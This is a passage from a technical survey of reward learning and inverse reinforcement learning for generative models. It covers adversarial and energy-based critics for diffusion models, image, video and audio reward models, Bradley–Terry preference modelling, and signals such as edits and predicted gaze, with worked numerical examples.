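The set $\mathcal{F}$ limits the critic, since the gap could otherwise grow without bound. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all functions whose slope never exceeds 1, the largest gap is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Fan and Lee proved that the gradient for shrinking the gap is an ordinary policy gradient with $f(x_0)$ as the reward for the finished image. Black and colleagues used the same formula a few months later, but with rewards they had not learned from demonstrations.

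The usual yardstick for such methods is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image classifier turns each image into a list of features, and the FID compares the means $m$ and covariances $C$ of the features for real and generated images:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m_p-m_\pi\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_p+C_\pi-2(C_pC_\pi)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better, and two identical sets of images score 0. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs, Fan and Lee report that SFT-PG cut the FID of a ten-step sampler from 29.43 to 2.28. The original model scored 3.03 with 1,000 steps. A fine-tuned model can beat the original because the critic compares its outputs with real images, not with the original's.

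### An energy function as the reward

Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models*, replace the critic with an energy function $E$, which defines a probability distribution over images:

$$q(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)/\tau}}{Z}.$$

Low energy means high probability, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly probability depends on energy. Their method, DxMI, trains the energy function and the generator against each other:

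$$\min_q\max_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q).$$

The normalising constant $Z$ is intractable, as it was for text, but it appears in both divergences. Writing $\mathcal{H}$ for entropy,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac{1}{\tau}\mathbb{E}_p[E]+\log Z-\mathcal{H}(p),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\tfrac{1}{\tau}\mathbb{E}_\pi[E]+\log Z-\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $\log Z$ and leaves

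$$\tfrac{1}{\tau}\big(\mathbb{E}_p[E]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[E]\big)+\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\mathcal{H}(p).$$

The entropy of the real images, $\mathcal{H}(p)$, is fixed, so it does not affect training. The energy function learns to give real images low energy and generated images high energy, while the generator learns to produce varied images with low energy. If one image has energy 1.0 and another 1.2, then at $\tau=0.1$ the ideal generator makes the first $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the second. Without the entropy term, it would make only the first.

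This is maximum-likelihood IRL with an entropy bonus in place of a reference model. When the generator has fully adapted to the current energy function, $\pi$ equals $q$ and the second divergence is zero. The energy function then minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood. If both networks are flexible enough, $p=q=\pi$ at equilibrium, and the reward $-E$ equals $\tau\log p$ plus a constant. In practice, a penalty on large energies distorts this a little. Yoon and colleagues note that several earlier papers used the same objective. Their contribution was to use a diffusion model as the generator, which is difficult for two reasons.

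### A value function instead of back-propagation

The entropy of the finished images is hard to compute because it depends on their probabilities, which are intractable for a diffusion model. Improving the generator directly is also hard, because the energy's gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. This takes a lot of memory, and the gradient can vanish or explode.

DxMI avoids both by scoring the whole path from noise $x_T$ to image $x_0$. Two distributions over paths differ at least as much as the distributions over their endpoints, so a divergence between paths is an upper bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$. With a simple Gaussian model of how an image might turn back into noise, minimising the bound means minimising

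$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[E(x_0)+\tau\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\log\pi(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)+\frac{\|x_{t-1}-x_t\|^2}{2s_t^2}\Big)\Big].$$

The logarithm rewards randomness at each step, and the squared distance penalises large jumps. The algorithm sets $s_t$ from the average size of the model's jumps. For Gaussian steps, the entropy depends only on how much noise the model adds, so the entropy term trains the noise level at each step. This term doesn't directly measure the variety of the finished images.

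A value function $V_t(x_t)$ then predicts the total cost still to come from a noisy image $x_t$, so lower values are better. At the end of the path, it equals the energy. Each round of training has four parts:

1. Generate an image and keep all the noisy images along the way.
2. Lower the energy of a real image and raise that of the generated one.
3. Move each $V_t(x_t)$ towards the cost of the next step plus $V_{t-1}(x_{t-1})$.
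4. Take one denoising step from some of the stored noisy images, and change the generator so that the cost of the step plus the next value goes down.

The gradient in part 4 passes through a single step, because the value function already summarises the rest of the path. SFT-PG also trains a value function, but uses it to make its policy gradient less noisy and to keep the critic from changing too sharply. DxMI uses the slope of the value function to determine how the generator should change the image.

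For photographs, Yoon and colleagues simplified this further by using one network as both the energy function and the value function at every noise level. They also replaced the calculated penalty in part 3 with a fixed one that depends only on the step number.

### Results in ten steps or fewer

The table gives the FIDs that Yoon and colleagues reported in 2024. The last column is for the original model and includes the number of network runs it needed.

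| | Before DxMI | After DxMI | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps | 35.85 | 3.19 | 3.21 (1,000 runs) |
| ImageNet at 64×64, 10 steps | 50.27 | 2.68 | 2.44 (79 runs) |
| ImageNet at 64×64, 4 steps | 82.95 | 3.21 | 2.44 (79 runs) |

DxMI recovered nearly all the quality lost by cutting the number of steps, but other fast generators were still better in some cases. On 256×256 bedroom photographs, DxMI scored 5.93 in four steps, while a consistency model, which learns to go from noise almost directly to the finished image, scored 5.22 in two. On CIFAR-10, a consistency model scored 2.93 in two steps, and the adversarial network StyleGAN-XL scored 1.85 in one.

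Yoon and colleagues also tested SFT-PG from the same starting checkpoint and measured an FID of 4.82, more than twice the 2.28 that Fan and Lee reported. They also measured a higher FID for the untrained ten-step sampler, 35.85 against Fan and Lee's 29.43, so part of the difference probably comes from how the two groups computed FID. The direct comparison favours DxMI, but comparing FIDs across papers would be unwise.

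On CIFAR-10, the fixed penalty per step contributed more than the maximum-entropy principle. Removing this penalty raised the FID from 3.19 to 5.18, which is worse than SFT-PG. Setting the temperature to zero in the generator's update, which removes both the entropy term and the penalty on jumps, raised it only to 3.77. On ImageNet with ten steps, a zero temperature barely changed the FID, from 2.68 to 2.72.

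FID can hide differences in precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that resemble something the generator produces. On ImageNet, the ten-step model had higher precision than the original (0.78 against 0.71) but lower recall (0.57 against 0.67), so its images were more convincing but covered less of the data. On CIFAR-10, recall rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The FIDs are slightly optimistic, because Yoon and colleagues picked the version with the best FID from those saved during training.

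### Entropy matters more for the reward than for the images

The entropy term improved the energy function more than the generator. In a test on points from eight clusters in a plane, the generated points matched the data about equally well without the term ($\tau=0$) and with it ($\tau=0.1$). Yoon and colleagues also measured how well the energy separated real points from random ones, using the AUC, the probability that a random point gets a higher energy than a real one. The AUC was 0.71 without the entropy term and 0.90 with it, close to the best possible value of 0.91.

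The theory explains the difference. Without an entropy bonus, the generator can match the varied real data only if all real examples have the same energy, so the reward stops distinguishing between them, as in other adversarial training. With the bonus, the generator also samples from slightly worse regions, which gives the energy function negative examples there.

That matters most when the goal is the reward function itself. Yoon and colleagues trained an energy function to find manufacturing defects in photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials, using only images of undamaged items for training. A pretrained network turned each photograph into a 14×14 grid of feature lists, the energy function scored every cell, and the highest energy in the grid served as the defect score. Their method, DxMI, detected defects with an average AUC of 97.0%, compared with 96.5% for UniAD, a specialised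 detector. Without the entropy term, its AUC fell to 67.9%. DxMI scored 97.1% at locating defects, and 84.6% without the entropy term.

An energy function can be learned without an adversarial game. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) builds the denoiser as the gradient of an energy function, so ordinary diffusion training also learns the reward. This guarantees that the denoiser's output is a gradient field, which Nuti and colleagues could only approximate when they subtracted one diffusion model from another. Ji and colleagues tested the method on robot manipulation, not image generation, and found that its reward was better for later RL than those from adversarial IRL.

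### Learning to steer a frozen generator

A sampler has settings that people usually tune by trial and error. Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026), in *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leave the denoiser unchanged and train a small policy to choose these settings at each step, after looking at the current noisy image. They tried three kinds of control:

- how strongly to exaggerate the influence of the class label, known as guidance;
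- how much fresh noise to inject;
- whether to go back to one of four earlier noise levels and try again.

Nobody knows the best settings, so there are no expert actions to imitate. Instead, the demonstrations are real images with different amounts of noise added. The policy learns to produce intermediate noisy images with the same distribution as the demonstrations. A critic estimates the ratio $\rho$ of the demonstrations' density to the policy's density at each point, and the policy learns from this ratio by RL.

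Bourdrez and colleagues describe the method as having no explicit reward, but the ratio $\rho$ acts as one. Their gradient formula works for many divergences. For the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{real}\,\|\,\text{policy})$, the reward is $\rho$ itself, up to a constant, and for the reverse divergence it is $\log\rho$, the critic's logit. Suppose one kind of image is four times as common in the data as in the policy's output, and another is four times as common in the policy's output as in the data. With the forward divergence, their rewards are 4 and 0.25, so the policy gains most by producing images it has generated too rarely. With the reverse divergence, they are 1.39 and −1.39, so the policy is penalized for unrealistic images as strongly as it is rewarded for those it has generated too rarely. Consistent with this, the forward divergence gave higher recall in all eight experimental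 comparisons, and the reverse gave equal or higher precision.

The gains in FID were small and mixed. On CIFAR-10, adaptive guidance scored 2.02, compared with 2.07 for the best constant setting. For noise injection on ImageNet, the hand-tuned settings were slightly better, at 2.12 against 2.14. Going back to earlier noise levels scored 2.96 on ImageNet with about 52 network runs, while the baseline scored 3.01 with 350. On photographs of faces, going back took more runs than the baseline and didn't improve the FID.

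The stronger argument for the method is that it can reduce the computation needed for tuning, though this depends on how fine a grid search it replaces. On ImageNet, training the policy took about a ninth of the computation of a grid search with eight values for each of three settings. A coarser search, with five values for each of two settings, would have taken less than half the computation of training the policy. The policy also adds between 16% and 40% to the computation for every image.

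*AdaGen* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a policy to steer a frozen generator, and compares three rewards for it. Optimising FID directly gave a score of 2.56, but the images still looked poor. FID also describes a whole collection, so it doesn't measure how good each image is. A fixed reward model trained on human votes scored single images, but the generated images drifted towards one style. A critic that kept learning to separate real from generated images gave a better balance of quality and variety. With this critic, the method improved the FID of VAR, a generator that works from coarse to fine detail, from 1.92 to 1.59.

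### Text-to-image models and reference images

For a text-to-image model, the demonstrations can be a set of reference images that show the desired look. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains Stable Diffusion 3 this way. Its critic is a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a pretrained vision network that stays fixed. The classifier scores the whole image and randomly chosen patches, and learns to distinguish reference images from generated ones. It is updated ten times for each generator update. The generator learns with GRPO, in groups of 16 images per prompt.

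Twelve evaluators compared pairs of images and preferred the new model's to the original's for aesthetics 72.4% of the time. They also preferred the new model's images to those from a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning in over 70% of comparisons, for both aesthetics and image quality. The new model rendered requested text more accurately than the original (69% against 59%), but fine-tuning reached 68%, so the critic's advantage over fine-tuning was mainly in how the images looked.

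Mao and colleagues generated the reference images with another model, Qwen-Image, so the critic learned to recognise that model's output, and part of the improvement amounts to distillation. The same method can move a generator towards other styles. When the references were anime or science-fiction pictures, Stable Diffusion 3 adopted those styles.

### Resemblance and quality

A critic of this kind measures resemblance to the reference images, and an energy function measures how common an image is in the training data. Neither is the same as what a user wants. Suppose nine out of ten photographs of dogs in the data were taken outdoors, and the indoor and outdoor photographs are otherwise equally varied. An ideal energy function then gives an indoor photograph an energy $\tau\log 9$, or about $2.2\tau$, higher than an outdoor one, although it may be just as good. The entropy term in DxMI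 allows for this during training, so the generator should still produce one indoor picture in ten. But using the energy to choose the best of several images would favour the outdoor ones, even if the user had asked for a dog on a sofa.

Mao and colleagues' critic isn't given the prompt, so it can't score a picture of the cat that a user requested above an equally good picture of a dog. Scores on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear, still rose from 0.61 to 0.69, perhaps because objects are easier to recognise in clearer pictures. Developers need other information to reward what users ask for, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines human preferences with written rubrics.

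Su, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoRe* that a critic trained only on real and generated videos can satisfy its objective by detecting faint traces of the generator that nobody would notice. Removing those traces doesn't make a video better. The researchers therefore add real videos labelled as low-quality, for example because the motion is unstable. The critic has to rank good real videos above both the generated ones and the poor real ones, so being real is no longer enough for a high score. The critic can also keep learning once the generated videos are hard to distinguish from real ones.

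Even with the critic retrained, the videos eventually became almost static in runs where the generator was always trained towards a fixed high score. A benchmark score for the amount of motion rose from 68 to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20. Su and colleagues changed the generator's goal so that training stops raising a video's score once it matches the score of a real video for the same prompt. They also added a term that keeps the critic's internal features similar for the two videos. With both changes, the motion score stayed above 80, and the overall VBench score rose from 83.96 to 84.92. The added term also makes the generator partly copy the camera and object movements of the real video. All the reported runs included the low-quality real videos, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

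## Comparisons, ratings, gaze and other signals of preference

Besides demonstrating good outputs, people reveal what they want when they pick the better of two images, rate a reply, rewrite a clumsy sentence or complain. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat all of these signals as choices, so one formula can turn any of them into evidence about a reward function.

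### Every signal as a choice

The formula needs the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person chose from, and a rule $\psi$ that links each option to an output. It makes the probability of choosing an option $c$ rise exponentially with the reward of its output:

$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\kappa\,r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}e^{\kappa\,r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks good options. At $\kappa=0$ they choose at random, and when $\kappa$ is large they almost always choose the best option. If an option could lead to several outputs, the formula uses their average reward.

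For a demonstration, the options are all the outputs the person could have produced, and each option stands for itself. With $\kappa=1$ and a reward linear in features, this is the maximum-entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi routes. A comparison has only two options, so the sum has two terms.

A correction is less obvious. Suppose a robot arm is following a path $\xi_R$ and a person pushes it by $\Delta q$ at one moment. The options are all the pushes the person could have given. The rule bends the rest of the path smoothly to fit the push, which gives $\xi_R+A^{-1}\Delta q$, where the matrix $A$ determines how far the change spreads along the path. The probability of the push is then

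$$P(\Delta q\mid r)=\frac{e^{\kappa\,r(\xi_R+A^{-1}\Delta q)}}{\sum_{\Delta q'}e^{\kappa\,r(\xi_R+A^{-1}\Delta q')}}.$$

Jeon and colleagues fit several other signals into the same form.

| Signal | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every output the person could have produced | Itself |
| Comparison | The two outputs shown | Itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The path, bent to fit the push |
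| Improvement | The original and the improved version | Itself |
| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | Any behaviour that complies |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected |

If the signals are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply, so one reward function can learn from several kinds of evidence.

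### The Bradley–Terry model

With two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $\kappa$ absorbed into the scale of the reward, the choice formula becomes

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred})=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ as $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. When people choose $y_w$, maximising the probability of that choice means minimising $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. Direct preference optimisation applies the same loss to log ratios.

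If one output's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that people will prefer it with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.73$. The loss is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they don't. When they do, the training step pushes the two rewards further apart in proportion to the predicted probability of the other choice, which is 0.27. At a gap of 3 that probability is only 0.05, so pairs the model already ranks correctly and confidently have little influence.

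The formula also links the probabilities of different comparisons. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the gap between A and C must be 2, and people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real choices may not follow this rule. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that the model assumes a preference depends only on the separate qualities of the two images, not on any interaction between them. This assumption allows a reward model to score an image on its own.

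### What comparisons and demonstrations reveal

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to reach a goal on the other side of a rug. The unknown reward has weights for walking on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. When a person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, the comparison rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug. It gives no information about the goal's weight, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug shows that the person also prefers it to paths that never reach the goal and paths that graze the edge of the rug, so it narrows the possible values of all three weights.

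A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. A choice among $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences could carry up to 133 bits, although much of that information describes grammar and other things a pretrained model has already learned.

The extra information depends on the formula's assumption that someone who demonstrates a poem chose it from all possible poems. But a person who demonstrates a dull poem may be unable to write a better one. In a comparison, the options are known because the person is shown them. People can also compare outputs that they could not have produced, as well as the model's own outputs, which may contain mistakes that no demonstration would show.

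Demonstrations and comparisons work well together. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative signal early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more informative later.

### Ratings and rewards for single responses

A comparison shows which output is better, but both may be bad. In the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), people instead give each image a score. The reward model predicts a probability for each score from 1 to 5, and the reward is the average score weighted by these probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, the reward is 4.2. Training minimises the squared difference between the reward and the human score. The Qwen team tried both kinds of data and found that RL with the rating-based reward gave better-looking images with fewer flaws.

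One person's rating of 4 may be another person's 3, a problem that comparisons avoid. People may also judge behaviour relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat punishment as evidence that the behaviour the person expected was better than the actual behaviour.

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, try to give each response its own reward without collecting ratings. (They are a different group from the developers of RARO.) Their method, AVA, infers a normal distribution $q$ for the reward at every token. The exact distribution given the data is intractable, so AVA uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to it. For demonstrations, AVA maximises

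$$\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)+\lambda\log q_t\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-\gamma Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary likelihood. The second keeps the reward's distribution close to the prior, a standard normal. The third pulls the reward toward the drop in Q-value from one token to the next, much as in inverse soft Q-learning. If the Q-value drops by 1.5, $\lambda=1$ and the reward's standard deviation stays at 1, the best mean for the reward is 0.75, halfway between the drop and the prior's mean of zero.

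For preference pairs, AVA raises the likelihood of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. It also adds a term that widens the gap between their final rewards, so it still relies partly on comparisons. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. AVA determines that constant through the prior and the Q-values, without any human judgement of how good a single response is.

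Cai and colleagues trained reward models with 117 and 140 million parameters on three sets of preferences. AVA picked the preferred response more often than a Bradley–Terry model in all six tests, by 0.3 to 7.3 percentage points. The advantage mostly disappeared when they used the rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On helpfulness, the AVA-trained model tied with the Bradley–Terry version in 97% of comparisons. When they trained the policy directly on the preferences, AVA beat direct preference optimisation by only about one point on each task.

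In several tests, AVA trained only on the preferred responses appeared to do nearly as well as AVA trained on pairs. That result needs checking, because five of the six accuracies for the version trained only on preferred responses are identical to those of a different variant that uses pairs. Two other variants in the same table also share five of their six figures.

### Reward models for images

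Researchers have scaled up image reward models mainly by collecting more comparisons. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 start from a pretrained vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and most replace its next-token output with a single score. *MSRL* (2026) calls these scoring models discriminative reward models and contrasts them with generative ones, which output a preference in words. The table includes two models for other media.

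| Reward model | Media | Preference pairs | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3++ | Images | 212,000 | 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, 86.7% on HPDv3 |
| Arena | Images | Over 5 million | – |
| Omni-Reward | Text, images, video, audio, 3D | 317,000, partly labelled by AI | 73.7% on its own benchmark |
| VA-Judger | Video with sound | 10,300 | 68.4% on its own benchmark |

*HPSv3++* (2026) addresses the problem that reward models go out of date as image generators change. Its predecessor, HPSv3, was trained mostly on images from older generators. As RL made a newer generator's images more alike, the spread of HPSv3's scores within a group shrank from 1.07 to 0.82, which left less signal to train on. The new dataset has six images from Qwen-Image, a recent generator, for each of 185,000 prompts. People compared pairs of these images separately on how well they followed the prompt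 and how good they looked. The new model agrees with people more often than HPSv3 does on GenAI-Bench (76.3% against 70.8%) and HPDv3 (86.7% against 76.9%), but slightly less often on two older benchmarks.

It also reached 88.1% on prompt-following and 79.1% on looks in its own tests, but those tests were favourable because the developers kept only pairs on which at least one of two automatic judges agreed with the human label. This removed almost a third of the raw data, and one of the judges was HPSv3. A comparison of trained generators is more convincing. Twelve people compared images for 100 prompts and preferred the generator trained with HPSv3++ to the one trained with HPSv3 77.5% of the time.

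Arena runs a website where people vote between images by two unnamed models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses votes on images by more than 100 models to train a reward model with 27 billion parameters. To measure how much more data helped, the researchers trained the generator FLUX.2 with early and late versions of this reward model, together with written checklists. A Gemini model then compared the resulting images with those of the original generator. The trained generator won 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model had trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. The first tenfold increase in data raised the win rate about twice as much as the next fiftyfold increase.

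A generator trained on the preference reward alone won only 50.7% of comparisons, partly because votes seldom depend on whether every requested object is present. To address this, a language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the reward is the share that a vision-language model answers with yes. Checklists for requested content raised the win rate to 58.9%. A second checklist, which penalises unrequested additions only when the prompt calls for strict adherence, raised it to 64.2%. The final version, which also averages the weights of two training runs, raised FLUX.2's rating on the Arena website by 69 points. On the usual Elo scale, voters should prefer the final version to the original about 60% of the time.

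Benchmark accuracy is an imperfect guide to how useful a reward will be. *RubricRM* (2026) reports that some of GenAI-Bench's roughly 1,700 comparisons have the wrong images or labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained two rewards to prefer real web captions to altered ones, each using a different half of the alterations. They tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points when judging hallucinations. Retraining the reward on a model's own outputs, labelled by a verifier, reduced hallucinations in captions and improved generated images but lowered the reward's score on every reward benchmark.

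### Video and sound

Automatic measures of video and sound agree poorly with people when a clip contains both. A measure of image quality, for example, can't detect that the sound doesn't match the picture, as when a dog meows. *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automatic measures on 1,150 human comparisons. Each agreed with people between 50% and 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the best combination of measures reached 58.7%.

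The paper's own reward model takes two clips with sound, generates a short assessment of each on five criteria and then selects one. Its choices matched people's 68.4% of the time overall, and 63.4% of the time on clips from commercial generators absent from its training. The researchers used it to train the video generator LTX-2. Twenty people compared three versions of each clip and chose the one from the newly trained generator 62.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% for a model trained on separate automatic measures and 10.1% for the original. However, an automatic measure of timing errors between picture and sound rose from 0.43 to 0.59 for the newly trained generator. The model trained on separate measures, which included this one, reduced it to 0.23.

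In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model for text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. They tested it on 3,725 human-labelled pairs. It matched the labels 73.7% of the time without ties and 65.4% of the time when a tie was a possible answer, slightly below the 66.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model. Existing models did worst on generated audio, 3D objects and image editing. Omni-Reward's training data mainly covers text, images and video, so its ability to judge audio must come largely from what it learned in other media.

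### Reasons and written criteria

A choice between clips doesn't show why someone made it, so Huang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the criteria behind each choice, such as sound quality or synchronisation. They then trained the reward model with a reward of its own. Half of this reward is for picking the clip that people preferred, and the other half is the share of the marked criteria on which the model scores that clip higher. If an annotator marked sound quality and synchronisation, and the model picks the preferred clip but scores it higher only on sound quality, the reward is $\tfrac12(1+\tfrac12)=0.75$. Accuracy rose from 57.8% for the base model before this training to 68.4% after it, but the training also used the choices themselves, so the gain from the reasons alone is unknown.

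Jin and colleagues give the reward model a written criterion $c$ as an input, so the reward becomes $r(c,x,y)$. The model can then rank the same two images differently for a user who wants realism and a user who wants bright colours. They used GPT-4o to write criteria for 69,000 training pairs, and three other models checked that the criteria matched the labels. People wrote the criteria in the test set. Their model, Omni-Reward, scored about 20% higher on this test than its base model, but this gain again combines the effects of the criteria and of ordinary preference data.

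### Edits and follow-up messages

Users of a writing assistant often edit its drafts, leaving a record of both the original and the edited text. Jeon and colleagues' "improvement" signal treats the edited version as preferred to the original, so the Bradley–Terry loss applies directly. One could also treat the edit as a correction chosen from all possible edits. This would extract more information, since it assumes the user preferred that edit to every other one. It would be risky for text, because many users fix one glaring error and leave the rest.

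The decision to edit at all may also be informative. Someone who throws a draft away instead of correcting a few words probably thought it was worse than a draft they would have edited. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a meta-choice, and their experiments suggest that a robot can learn more by taking it into account. The experiments did not involve text, so they don't show how much a writing assistant would gain.

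Follow-up messages and critiques fit the "instruction" row of the table. Suppose a user writes "make it shorter" when the only shorter replies are a good summary and an empty page. Both replies satisfy the message, but a user who wanted the empty page could have written "delete it", so the message is evidence that the user wants the summary. Say the reply the user wants has a reward of 2 and the other has a reward of 0. "Make it shorter" then has an average reward of 1 for either kind of user, while "delete it" has a reward of 2 for a user who wants the empty page and 0 for a user who wants the summary. With $\kappa=1$, a user who wants the summary writes "make it shorter" 73% of the time, and a user who wants the empty page writes it 27% of the time. If both kinds of user were equally likely at the start, the message raises the probability that this user wants the summary from 50% to 73%.

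The hard part in practice is deciding which outputs comply with a message and which other messages the user considered. A critique such as "this sounds cold" could refer to many features of a reply. Language models can now do some of this interpretation, as when they turn prompts into checklists, but any mistakes end up in the reward.

### Predicted gaze

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) tests whether eye movements, a signal that people give without meaning to, can improve a reward model for text. It uses predicted eye movements rather than recordings of the people who judged the responses. The predictions come from two existing models trained on recordings of other readers. One predicts the total time readers spend on each word, and the other predicts five quantities, including the length of the first look and the number of looks.

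A small network converts these numbers into the same kind of vectors that represent the text. The reward model receives these vectors either before the text vectors or added to them, and learns from human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives its percentage accuracy on held-out pairs, with the best result for each model.

| | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
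|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.9 | 70.2 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.5 | 71.5 | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 |

The gains are between 4 and 9 percentage points, but they start from weak baselines. Each model trained on only about 6,000 pairs, and on HelpSteer2 the text-only versions barely beat guessing. The test sets have about 400 pairs each, so chance alone could shift any of these accuracies by 2 or 3 points. On RewardBench, Mistral's accuracy rose from 41.2% with text only, which is worse than guessing, to 60.5%. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report this as a gain of over 40%.

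Predicted gaze is calculated from the text, so it can't add information about what a particular annotator thought. It can only help the reward model find features of the text that would otherwise take more data to learn. Reading time depends heavily on a word's length and rarity, and the comparison with a text-only model doesn't show whether those simpler measurements would have helped as much. Recorded gaze could contain new information, but it requires equipment and raises privacy concerns.

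### Learning the link from behaviour to reward

Each of these methods assumes a link between what people do and what they want. Real behaviour departs from it in many ways at once, because people make mistakes, plan badly and use gestures that achieve nothing by themselves. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning the link from examples.

The training data are tasks with known rewards, together with behaviour that people, or simulations of them, produced for each task. One network $f$ summarises the behaviour $\tau$. Another network $g$ takes this summary and a state $s$ and predicts the state's reward. Training minimises the squared error

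$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(s,f(\tau))-r(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

On a new task, the networks take only the behaviour as input, and their predictions serve as the reward for RL. The behaviour can be poor, as long as it relates to the reward in the same way as in the training data.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predicted reward approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. Suppose a gesture means "go left" 70% of the time and "go right" 30% of the time, and reaching the intended side earns a reward of 1. The predicted reward is then 0.7 on the left and 0.3 on the right, so a policy that maximises it goes left, which is the best choice given only that gesture.

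All the experiments used a simulated robot arm and simulated behaviour. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed a hand reaching towards the goal. The score is 1 if the object is at the goal throughout and 0 if, on average, it is no closer to the goal than when it started. The learned reward led to a score of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true reward and about zero for behaviour cloning and two adversarial methods. The method also worked when the hand circled a point that was consistently wrong. The other methods could not have succeeded in these tests, because they assume that demonstrations show good behaviour and they had no access to the tasks with known rewards.

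The main drawback is the need for those tasks. The largest experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. For simple reaching with the circling demonstrations, 80 tasks with 100 labels each gave a score of 0.50, compared with 0.93 for the full data. The labels also have to cover every region the policy might explore. When they did not, the learned reward had false peaks that RL could exploit. For a writing assistant, the equivalent data would pair users' edits and messages with a separate record of what those users wanted, which reward learning is usually meant to infer.

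## Speech, molecules and records of human behaviour

Researchers have applied the same methods to other kinds of demonstrations, inferring rewards from speech recordings, drug-like molecules, eye movements and YouTube comments.

| | Speech | Molecules | Visual search | YouTube comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | The text, a sample of the voice and the sounds so far | The start of a string that describes a molecule | What the viewer knows so far about a picture | High or low view count |
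| Action | The next sound token | The next character | The next place to look | How much to comment, and how favourably |
| Demonstrations | Real recordings | Compounds with the desired activity | People's eye movements | Comments and ratings on 140,000 videos |
| Purpose | Better speech | Better candidate drugs | Explaining where people look | Explaining when people comment |

How to test a learned reward depends on its purpose. If the aim is to improve outputs, researchers should assess their quality with a measure that was not used in training. If the aim is to explain behaviour, the reward should predict what new people do, or what people do in new situations, better than a simpler explanation would.

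### Preferring real recordings to synthetic speech

Many text-to-speech systems are language models whose tokens stand for short pieces of sound. *SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that these systems suffer from a mismatch between training and use, much like exposure bias in text. Its remedy resembles self-play fine-tuning, with real recordings as the preferred outputs, so nobody has to score the system's own speech. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) points out that in ordinary RL, by contrast, the system has to synthesise every attempt before it can be scored.

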